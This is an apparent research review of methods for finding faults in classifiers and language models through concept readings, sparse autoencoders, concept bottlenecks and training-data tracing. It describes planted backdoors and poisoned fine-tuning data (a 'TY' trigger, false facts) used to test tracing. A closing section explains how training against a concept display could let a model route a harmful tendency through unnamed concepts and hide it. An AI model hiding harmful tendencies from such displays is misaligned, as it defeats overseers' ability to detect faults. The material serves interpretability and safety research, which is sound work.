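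In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) returned to SHIFT's task with a way of choosing latents that needs less computation, and extended it to a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. They report accuracy comparable to SHIFT's. Their method, CircuitLasso, records the latents' activations and fits a linear formula that predicts the label from them, with a penalty on the total size of the weights. The penalty drives most weights to zero, and the latents with nonzero weights form the list for inspection. The method requires no interventions on the language model or gradients through it.

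The saving makes diagnosis less reliable. A formula fitted to recorded activations identifies what correlates with the label, and Yin and colleagues state that they do not aim to recover individual causal effects. Penalties of this type also tend to keep one of several interchangeable predictors and drop the others. If a classifier could infer gender from either of two latents, the list might include only one, and an engineer who removed it would leave the other in place.

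### Why removal can fall short

In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) give two reasons why removing a concept may not be enough. They tested only image classifiers, so the results apply to language models only by analogy. First, the remaining concepts may still carry some of the removed concept's information. For example, "husband" still carries information about gender after "she" is removed. Second, a classifier that relied heavily on a shortcut may have learned too little about anything else. If gender predicts every training label, for example, the classifier gains little by giving much weight to "hospital", and that weight is still too small after gender is removed.

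Six people each reviewed the concepts of two kinds of classifier and marked the irrelevant ones. The classifiers were PIP-Net, which represents concepts as patches of training images, and a post-hoc concept bottleneck, which uses short text descriptions. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so the background is the shortcut. MetaShift contains another known spurious correlation. The figures are accuracies on the worst group.

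| Classifier and data | Original | Concepts removed | Removed, then ordinary retraining | Removed, then CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Post-hoc bottleneck, Waterbirds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Post-hoc bottleneck, MetaShift | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

Removing concepts helped PIP-Net a little and damaged the post-hoc bottleneck. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the results differed because the bottleneck had only about 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 in PIP-Net, so it had fewer left to use.

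Ordinary retraining did not solve the problem, because the training pictures still had the same backgrounds. The bottleneck's leading concepts for waterbirds originally included "beach", "harbor" and "lake". After removal and retraining, they included "water", and those for landbirds included "bamboo". Bontempelli and colleagues illustrated this kind of failure with an imagined yellow square that a classifier learns again after its developers have penalised it.

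SHIFT also retrained on biased data, but the shortcut did not return, probably because less of it was still available than in the image bottleneck. The language model was frozen and the rejected latents stayed at zero, which seems to have left the new probe little information about gender. The image bottleneck's features were frozen too, but the bottleneck could still use other background concepts that nobody had removed.

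Enouen and Galhotra's own method, CBDebug, changes the weight of each training picture. It first records how strongly the rejected concepts activate on every picture. It then shuffles the labels, which breaks any connection between background and bird, and trains a small classifier to tell the real combinations of activations and labels from the shuffled ones. If this classifier gives a combination a probability *η* of being shuffled, the picture's weight is:

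*u* = *η* / (1 − *η*)

Suppose there are 50 waterbirds, 45 on water and 5 on land, and 50 landbirds, 5 on water and 45 on land. After shuffling, we would expect 25 of each combination. A waterbird on water has *η* = 25/(25 + 45), or about 0.36, and a weight of about 0.56. A waterbird on land has *η* = 25/(25 + 5), or about 0.83, and a weight of 5. In each class, the 45 common pictures and the 5 rare ones now each have a total weight of 25, so the background no longer predicts the bird.

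Because a few pictures with very large weights can make training unstable, CBDebug also alters pictures that follow the usual pattern. It pastes or blends in material from a rejected concept, such as bamboo behind a waterbird, and keeps the label. This step did not always help. On Waterbirds, the post-hoc bottleneck did slightly better with reweighting alone (55.6%) than with both steps, although results varied by about 15 percentage points either way across users and training runs. When a language model, rather than people, marked the concepts, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

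Reweighting could not have replaced SHIFT in the biography experiment because it needs at least a few examples that break the pattern, and the training set contained no female professors. A developer could still rewrite some of the biographies with the opposite pronouns and names, which would show whether the classifier had also been using other cues correlated with gender.

### From an association to the training examples behind it

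If a concept has a harmful association, the developer may want to know which training examples taught the model that association. Guide Labs' retrieval finds passages that resemble an output, but those passages may not have caused it. This matters most when a passage resembles a mistake because it warns against that mistake. For example, a passage explaining that the symbol for silver is "Ag, not Na" would closely match the false answer that silver is Na, but training on that passage should make the false answer less likely.

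The direct test is to leave out an example, train the model again and compare. One such comparison per example would require as many training runs as there are examples. Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate the result from the finished model:

change in test loss ≈ (1/*n*) × *g*<sub>test</sub> · (*H*<sup>−1</sup> *g<sub>z</sub>*)

Here *n* is the number of training examples, and *g*<sub>test</sub> and *g<sub>z</sub>* are the gradients of the loss with respect to the model's weights, for the answer in question and for the training example *z*. The matrix *H* describes how these gradients change with the weights. If the answer is bad and the change is positive, the answer would have been less probable without *z*.

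The formula can be checked on a model with a single weight, which it outputs as its prediction for every input. If the training values are 1, 2 and 6 and the loss is half the squared error, the best weight is the mean, 3. Leaving out the 6 would change it to 1.5. The gradient for the 6 is 3 − 6 = −3 and *H* is 1, so the formula estimates a change of −1, giving a new weight of 2. The estimated change is in the right direction but a third too small. In this model, the error shrinks as the number of examples grows.

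Influence functions have other problems in large networks. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that found them fragile, numerically unstable or inaccurate. Each example's gradient has as many numbers as the model has trainable weights, so storing the gradients for every example takes a lot of space. Li and colleagues also observed that short responses produce larger gradients, which can make those responses rank higher regardless of their content.

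The same formula could be applied to a concept instead of an answer. If *g*<sub>test</sub> is the gradient of the activation of "dates and verses" on the question about 9.8 and 9.11, the result estimates which training examples led the model to activate that concept on that text. If it is the gradient of the concept's effect on the answer, the result estimates which examples shaped that effect. In principle, an engineer could then trace a misfire and a harmful association to separate training examples, though both estimates would have the weaknesses just described.

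Ranking individual training examples would not explain the gender classifier very well, because every male professor and every female nurse in the training set supported the shortcut, and leaving out any one of them would have changed almost nothing. The classifier could rely on gender because the training set had no female professors or male nurses, and a method that ranks existing examples can't list the missing ones. Tracing is more promising when a small group of examples is responsible, such as the 72 film reviews with actors' names that misled GPT-2.

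### Representation gradient tracing

Li and colleagues tested their own method, representation gradient tracing (RepT), on small groups of this kind. RepT uses hidden states instead of weights. For each training example, it records the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at the first token of the response. The hidden state summarises the request, and the gradient shows how the model's state would have to change to begin that response. RepT joins the two vectors into one and does the same for the bad answer. It scores each training example by the cosine similarity between its vector and the bad answer's vector, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.

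Li and colleagues planted faulty examples in the fine-tuning data of three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One set contained harmful requests with compliant answers. Another used a backdoor, in which the token "TY" at the start of a request changed the sentiment of the response. Two more contained false facts, one giving Na as the symbol for silver and the other replacing Canada with Korea. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B. The last three columns show the average number of planted examples among the 100 highest-ranked. LESS is a method based on the similarity of weight gradients.

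| Planted fault | Planted examples | Fault rate after training | RepT | LESS | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 250 of 5,000 | 100% | 99.6 | 42.5 | 5.6 |
| Backdoor | 250 of 5,000 | 99.2% | 99.9 | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| Silver as Na | 100 of 1,000 | 81.7% | 93.9 | 17.7 | 34.7 |
| Canada as Korea | 100 of 1,000 | 77.9% | 92.0 | 21.5 | 27.6 |

A random ranking would put 5 planted examples in the top 100 in the first two experiments and 10 in the others, so the influence function did no better than chance on the harmful answers and the backdoor. Llama-2-7B showed each fault in less than 1% of cases when Li and colleagues trained it only on clean data, which confirms that the planted examples together caused the faults in this model.

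The rival methods may be somewhat better than these figures imply. In a separate comparison of running times, Li and colleagues report a score of 85.1 out of 100 for LESS, on what appears to be the same model and the same search for harmful examples. RepT still scored higher, at 99.9, and took 0.37 hours, compared with 0.56 for LESS and 20 for the influence function. It also scored 98.5 on a model with 70 billion parameters.

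Li and colleagues say RepT identifies the samples and phrases that "causally influence" the model's behaviour. The experiments support a weaker claim, because the planted examples were also the ones that looked most like the bad answers. Most of the clean examples were general instructions unrelated to silver, so searching for the word might have found nearly all of the false examples, and searching for "TY" would have found the backdoor. None of the six methods compared was a plain text search.

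The score also may not distinguish training examples that support an answer from those that oppose it. A training example could have the same prompt state as the bad answer but exactly the opposite gradient. If the states and gradients are equally long, their contributions cancel and the score is 0, as one would want. If the states are ten times as long as the gradients, the score is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or 0.98, and the example would rank near the top as a cause of the answer it opposed. Li and colleagues found that combining states and gradients worked better than using either alone, so the gradient evidently contributed something in their tests.

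One way to separate influence from resemblance would be to add correct statements about silver to the training set and check whether RepT ranks them below the false ones. Another would be to delete the 100 highest-ranked examples, retrain the model, and compare the result with retraining after deleting 100 examples chosen by a text search. This would take little compute in the silver experiment, which has only 1,000 examples. It would take far more for an association that a model acquired during its original training, where nobody knows which documents to delete.

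## How reliable concept readings are for finding unknown faults

When Marks and colleagues removed gender from a profession classifier, they already knew that gender was the shortcut, and Eshuijs and colleagues had planted the actors' names themselves. An engineer investigating a new failure has no such head start. Concept inspection will lead this engineer to the fault only if four things are true:

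1. The label describes what the concept encodes.
2. The model uses the concept to produce its output.
3. The listed concepts include the cause of the failure.
4. A person who does not know the fault will recognise it in the list.

If, for example, each of these four conditions held in 80% of failures, independently of the others, the display would lead the engineer to the fault only about 41% of the time.

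### Labels that leave something out

The "sports" variable that Guide Labs describes, which also carries information about gender, is an example of concept leakage. Leakage can arise because an activation is a number on a scale, and a label only roughly determines how high that number should be. Training also rewards the model for predicting text, so the model can use small differences in the activation to store other information that helps it predict.

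Suppose that a concept labelled "sports" has an activation of 0.5 in text about sport, plus 0.2 if the text is about a woman. The concept raises the lead of "nurse" over "surgeon" by 3 times its activation. In a biography of a female surgeon that doesn't mention sport, the activation is 0.2, so the display shows "sports" adding 0.6 to the lead of "nurse", the wrong answer. The engineer suppresses the concept, and the lead falls by exactly 0.6. The attribution was correct, but the engineer now believes that the model associates sport with nursing. Changing "she" to "he" would expose the mistake, because the activation would fall to zero, but few people would think to try this on a concept called "sports".

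Leakage is hard to count, but researchers can measure how well a latent detects what its label names. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 automatic labels from Neuronpedia for each of four SAEs, from two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. For each label, GPT-4o-mini wrote passages that contained the concept. The passages without it included some that used a related word in a different sense. A passage with the concept scored higher on the latent than one without it about 70% of the time (0.695), compared with 50% for guessing.

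The researchers then ignored the latents' labels and used 144 labelled examples to choose the best latent for each concept. The figure rose to 0.917, so the dictionary often contained a better detector than the latent labelled with the concept. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic labelling, which tends to pick out particular words and miss more abstract ideas. But even the better latents may have been responding to particular words, since a simple classifier that counted words scored 0.914.

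An engineer looking for an unknown fault has to use the labels as they are, because no one can collect 144 examples of a concept before suspecting that it matters.

### What activates a latent and what it does

Automatic labels usually come from the texts that activate a latent, but the engineer wants to know how the latent affects the answer. *AxBench* also tested this effect by steering. A language model gave each steered answer marks from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The score was the harmonic mean of the three marks, so a zero on any of them made it zero. Steering with the labelled latents averaged 0.165, and the latents that had done much better at detection averaged slightly less, at 0.157. Asking for the concept in the prompt averaged 0.894, and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, averaged 0.615.

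The comparison with prompting matters little for debugging. Prompting is a good way to make a model mention baseball, but it can't be used to find out why the model mentioned baseball when it shouldn't have. The gap between detection and steering is more worrying, because it suggests that we may be able to describe accurately what activates a latent and still know little about its effect.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) attribute the poor steering results of SAEs to the choice of latents. They scored each latent on how well it represented its input and on how strongly it affected the output, and most latents scored high on only one. When they kept only latents with a strong effect on the output, SAEs steered better at layer 31 than any other method that changes hidden states, and at layer 20 they reached 90.7% of the best method's score.

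This remedy may not work everywhere. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a program that writes descriptions of what activates each latent and what the latent does. A language model then uses these descriptions to choose latents for steering. On 500 of the *AxBench* concepts in the smaller Gemma model, this method scored 23.2% higher than no selection and 30.5% higher than selection by output effect alone, which implies that selecting by output effect alone did about 6% worse than not selecting.

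In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead took their labels from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users had tagged their own posts with topics such as "baseball". They predicted that a post had a given tag if a latent was active on more than a threshold share of its tokens. For each forum and layer, they kept the 50 pairs of latents and tags that matched best. On several forums, steering with these latents worked about as well as the LoRA reference, but worse than prompting.

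Jørgensen and Hansen also found that testing the latents' effect on the output added little. Latents chosen only by what activated them usually pushed the text toward that topic. This seems to contradict Arad and colleagues, but each SAE had about 131,000 latents, and the 50 best matches may come from the minority that both respond to a topic and push the output toward it. Jørgensen and Hansen's result shows that accurate labels exist for some common topics, but a fault might involve any latent in the dictionary, including one whose label may be inaccurate.

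They checked their labels by steering partly because an earlier study had found that a neuron's apparent meaning can change with the texts used to inspect it. An engineer can likewise check a suspicious latent by looking at what activates it in the kind of text where the failure occurred, such as medical chats, as well as in the web pages behind its label.

### Readable labels on near-random directions

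Even a latent with an accurate label might be an artefact of the SAE that the model doesn't use. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the usual measures of quality would detect this. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, along with versions that limited how far training could change some of the random starting values. A "frozen decoder" keeps every latent's direction at its random starting value. A "frozen encoder" does the same for the patterns that determine which texts activate each latent. A "soft-frozen decoder" lets training change each direction, but keeps its cosine similarity to the random starting direction at 0.8 or higher.

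The soft-frozen SAEs did almost as well as the ordinary ones. To test interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described 200 latents from each SAE, and a second copy used the descriptions to predict which of 100 passages activated each latent. It was right 87% of the time for the soft-frozen SAEs and 90% for the ordinary ones. The researchers also predicted properties such as a review's sentiment from a single latent, scoring 0.69 with the soft-frozen SAEs and 0.72 with the ordinary ones. When they edited facts by changing latents, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72. A successful edit would, for example, change the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan without changing its answer for which language people speak there.

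These results are less damaging than "random" suggests, because a soft-frozen latent can still learn a lot. Gemma-2-2B's hidden state has 2,304 dimensions, and each SAE had 73,728 latents. If the starting directions are uniformly random, the closest one to a given concept will have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with it. Turning that direction toward the concept as far as the limit allows would raise the similarity to about 0.67. The fully frozen decoder is the fairer test, and it did worse on most measures. One SAE with a fully frozen decoder reproduced 58% of the variance of the hidden states, against 85% for its ordinary counterpart. For another type of SAE, the frozen decoder's editing scores were 0.57 to 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.74 for the ordinary version.

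The fully frozen SAEs matched the ordinary ones at predicting a property from a single latent; in one comparison, both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any given property by chance. The editing scores also call for caution, because the test trains a mask to choose which latents to change. A good score for a combination of many latents doesn't show that any one of them is a unit the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and explicitly not as a verdict against SAEs.

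A readable label and plausible example texts are therefore weak evidence that the model uses a latent. Interventions are better evidence. In several of the cases above, suppressing or adding chosen latents had a much larger effect than doing the same with random ones. But those random latents came from the same trained dictionary, so the comparison doesn't show that the dictionary had found the model's own units. SAEs trained on the same data can learn different latents, so an engineer could repeat the diagnosis with a second SAE trained from different starting values, and put less trust in an explanation that appears with only one of them.

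Guide Labs cites the random baselines as an argument for building concepts into the model during training. But Korznikov and colleagues did not test concept bottlenecks, so their results don't show that a bottleneck would do better.

### Concepts that are not on the list

Even a perfectly labelled list of concepts doesn't help if the cause of the failure isn't on it. Measuring how much an SAE misses requires knowing what it should have found, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial hidden states from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each state combined about 20 of these directions. Some directions appeared in up to 6% of the states, and others in only a few per million.

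Four types of SAE reproduced 71% of the variance in these data. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. An SAE can reproduce most of the variance while missing most directions because some directions appear far more often than others. In this experiment, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all appearances. The SAEs found these and missed nearly all of the rare ones.

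In a simpler version where all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three types recovered almost none, so the result depends heavily on the type of SAE. The artificial data also had unusually many active directions for their size, with 20 in 100 dimensions, while the researchers' SAEs for Gemma used 80 to 320 latents in 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues argue that recovery would be even harder on real data, because real concepts don't occur independently.

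The exact percentages may not carry over to language models, but the bias toward common concepts probably does, since it follows from training an SAE to reproduce hidden states as accurately as possible. This bias is bad for debugging because failures that ordinary testing missed are likely to involve something rare, which the dictionary tends to leave out.

A concept bottleneck has a different gap, in its list of named concepts. Guide Labs built its list from tags that a language model used to describe documents, so the list could easily include "Bible study" but not "numbers that look like verse references". If the bottleneck model uses the missing concept, it can store it among the unnamed concepts, in the residual, or in "Bible study". The display shows how much of an answer came from unnamed sources, which can reveal the first two cases. In the third case, called leakage, it would show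 an ordinary contribution from "Bible study".

### Planted artefacts in X-rays and dog pictures

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can find a fault that nobody has told them about. In their example, an engineer receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. The model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image, and the engineer has to discover this from explanations of the model's answers.

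To create such models, the researchers added an artefact (a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to all training pictures of one class. They did this for X-rays of hands (where the task is to estimate bone age), X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. To check whether each model used the artefact, they added it to pictures that the model had not assigned to the affected class and counted how often the answer switched to that class. A model counted as faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it happened less than 10% of the time for every artefact and class.

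Adebayo and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution highlights the parts of a picture that influenced the answer. TCAV, a concept method, measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with examples. The third kind uses influence functions to rank training pictures by their estimated influence.

When an engineer who knew about the tag looked at pictures containing it, feature attribution highlighted the tag. But it also highlighted the tag in sound models that ignored it. The table shows how similar the highlighting was to an ideal explanation that marks only the tag, where 1 means identical.

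| Method | Hands, faulty model | Hands, sound model | Dogs, faulty model | Dogs, sound model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For the dog pictures, the two kinds of model are almost impossible to tell apart, and with plain gradients the sound model looks slightly worse. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could easily reject a sound model.

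TCAV gave fewer false alarms. When the researchers tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, the scores distinguished faulty models from sound ones, but they did not for the blur. When the researchers tested only the ordinary medical concepts, as someone unaware of the artefact would, they found no significant difference, though this doesn't prove that there was none. This is the problem of missing concepts again, because TCAV can test only concepts that the user thought to define. An SAE has an advantage here because it might contain a latent for hospital tags without anyone having defined that concept, but the engineer would still have to notice it among the active latents and realise that it didn't belong there.

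Influence functions had a similar limitation. When a test picture contained the artefact, the training pictures ranked as most influential for a faulty model included more pictures with the artefact. To use this, the engineer has to choose a test picture with the artefact and know to look for it in the results.

The researchers also asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some participants knew in advance that the model might rely on an artefact. The table gives the median ratings.

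| Explanation | Not warned, sound model | Not warned, faulty model | Warned, sound model | Warned, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective for people without a warning. Unwarned participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV did give the faulty model a median rating one point lower than the sound one, while those with no explanation rated both the same. But a one-point difference may not mean much, because warned participants with no explanation rated the faulty model a point higher than the sound one. A rating of 3 would also be unlikely to stop anyone from releasing the model.

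### The reply to the 2022 experiment

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that Adebayo and colleagues' measures are hard to interpret and can't be compared between kinds of explanation. They showed this with artificial explanations. On the measure for known artefacts, highlighting exactly the right place scored 1.000, but pure noise scored 0.965. On the measure for unknown artefacts, the correct highlighting scored 0.991 and the noise scored 0.996. Because the measures barely distinguish perfect explanations from useless ones, they are little help in judging real explanations, which fall in between.

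The measure for unknown artefacts also can't show whether a difference in explanations would help an engineer notice a fault. It compares the explanations of a faulty model and a sound one on pictures without the artefact, and high similarity is taken as a sign that the engineer would notice nothing. For the hand X-rays, three of the four attribution methods scored only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity by Adebayo and colleagues' own rule of thumb. The explanations therefore differed, but those of two sound models might have differed too.

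Cardozo and colleagues replaced the engineer with a classifier. For each artefact, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on simple pictures of shapes. They then trained the classifier to tell faulty models from sound ones using explanations from 70 models of each kind, and tested it on the other 30 of each. With highlighted pictures as the explanations, it was right at least 98% of the time on one of the two sets of pictures, compared with 50% for guessing. It could often identify a faulty model even when the picture had no artefact and belonged to an unaffected class.

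Concept-based explanations were less informative. They gave the lowest accuracy in five of six comparisons, between 57% and 74%. Cardozo and colleagues suggest this is partly because a short list of concepts contains much less information than a whole highlighted picture. A short list is easier for people to read, but it may leave out the evidence of a fault.

This reply weakens the 2022 measures but not the study of 200 people, because the ratings did not depend on those measures. The classifier had also learned from 70 models with the same artefact, which an engineer looking for an unknown fault cannot do. Its success shows that explanations contain traces of a fault. Cardozo and colleagues say people often can't perceive these traces, but they did not test people.

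Both experiments used pictures, and people may find it easier to spot an odd concept in words than an odd patch in an X-ray. Adebayo and colleagues mention a similar test of attribution methods on text, in which Bastings and colleagues (2021) found that the results depended on the task and the kind of shortcut. Transluce's discovery of verse neurons behind the decimal error in a language model is encouraging, but one success doesn't show how many faults people would miss. To measure that, researchers could plant different faults in some copies of a language model and none in others, then give the concept displays to engineers who don't know which copies are faulty. The researchers would need to count both the faults the engineers found and the sound models they wrongly rejected. Comparing these results with those of a second group of engineers, who saw only the models' answers, would show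 how much the displays had helped.

### Guide Labs' five conditions

Guide Labs argues that tools fitted to a finished model are unreliable because nothing in the model's training made their explanations valid. It proposes five conditions that training should satisfy instead:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Nativeness | The listed variables are part of the computation that produces the output |
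| Agreement | The attribution predicts the effect of a change before anyone makes it |
| Validity | Training has prepared the model for changes of that kind |
| Interpretation | Each description accurately states what its variable encodes |
| Coverage | The listed variables account for at least a chosen share of the prediction, and the display reports the rest |

Agreement has an exact form. If removing a concept changes a logit by Δ*ℓ*, and the attribution predicted a change of Δ*ℓ*′, then:

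|Δ*ℓ* − Δ*ℓ*′| ≤ *ξ*

Here *ξ* is the largest error the developer accepts. For the concepts in Steerling-8B, the error is zero if the engineer removes a concept's term directly before the logits. For tokens, the error can be larger. In the earlier example of integrated gradients, removing the decimal point lowered the activation by twice the point's attribution of 0.4, so the attribution would satisfy the condition only if *ξ* were at least 0.4. The developer sets both *ξ* and the required coverage, so a claim that a model meets the five conditions means little without these two numbers.

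Nativeness, agreement and validity do not depend on a variable's label, so a variable that carries both sport and gender can satisfy all three under the label "sports", as Guide Labs acknowledges. Only interpretation can rule out this leakage, and it is much harder to verify than agreement. An engineer can check agreement by changing a number and running the model again, but checking a description requires thinking of what it might have left out.

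Guide Labs also points out that equally accurate models can work differently inside and give contradictory explanations for the same input. To address this, it fixes the list of concepts before training, so every model trained this way has the same list. This makes their displays easier to compare, but the models may still use a concept differently. If one model has a harmful association and another does not, their displays should differ.

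The five conditions don't cover whether a person will recognise the fault. A model could meet them all and still show an engineer 32 accurately named concepts, one of which is wrong for the task in a way only a specialist would notice. Guide Labs says its definition is not a claim to have made the whole model understandable, and the same caution should apply to what users can find with the model.

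### Training a model to be readable

Guide Labs reports that all its interpretability measures improved as it trained larger models. For example, the larger models predicted concept labels more accurately and separated named from unnamed concepts more cleanly. But the training losses directly reward both, so the models might have improved in these ways whether or not the concept readings show what causes their answers.

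The danger is clearest when developers train against a reading. Suppose the concept "explosives" adds 2.0 to the lead of a harmful answer, and the developers penalise the model whenever this concept is active. Training might remove the harmful tendency, as intended. But it might instead reduce the contribution of "explosives" to 0.1 and add 1.9 through an unnamed concept. The harmful answer would be as likely as before, but the penalty would be nearly gone and the display would look the same as after a real repair. Something similar happened in Enouen and Galhotra's image classifier, where "water" became a leading concept after people removed "beach", "harbor" and "lake".

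Guide Labs rewards concepts for matching their labels and does not penalise harmful ones, so training does not push the model to hide them. It reports reducing harmful answers from 80% to 29% by changing concepts while the finished model ran, which also puts no training pressure on the display. Because the named concepts are part of the sum that produces each logit, a concept that matches its label but has no direct effect on the answer will receive an attribution near zero. The display would then correctly show that the answer came from somewhere else.

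This defence works less well when named and unnamed concepts carry the same information. Guide Labs penalises this overlap, but it still rose late in pretraining. Most of the effect of "explosives" on the output could then come from an unnamed copy, while the named concept stayed active enough to match the labels. The engineer would see a small contribution from "explosives" and look elsewhere for the cause.

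An SAE fitted after training avoids this problem because the model wasn't trained to produce particular SAE readings, as long as developers don't use those readings to train it later. The SAE has the weaknesses that Guide Labs objects to, but they differ from those of the built-in concepts, so each tool can be used to check the other. An engineer could fit an SAE to Steerling-8B's hidden states and compare its latent for explosives with the built-in concept on the same prompts. If the latent is strongly active where the built-in concept is weak, the engineer can suppress each one separately to see which the answer depends on.
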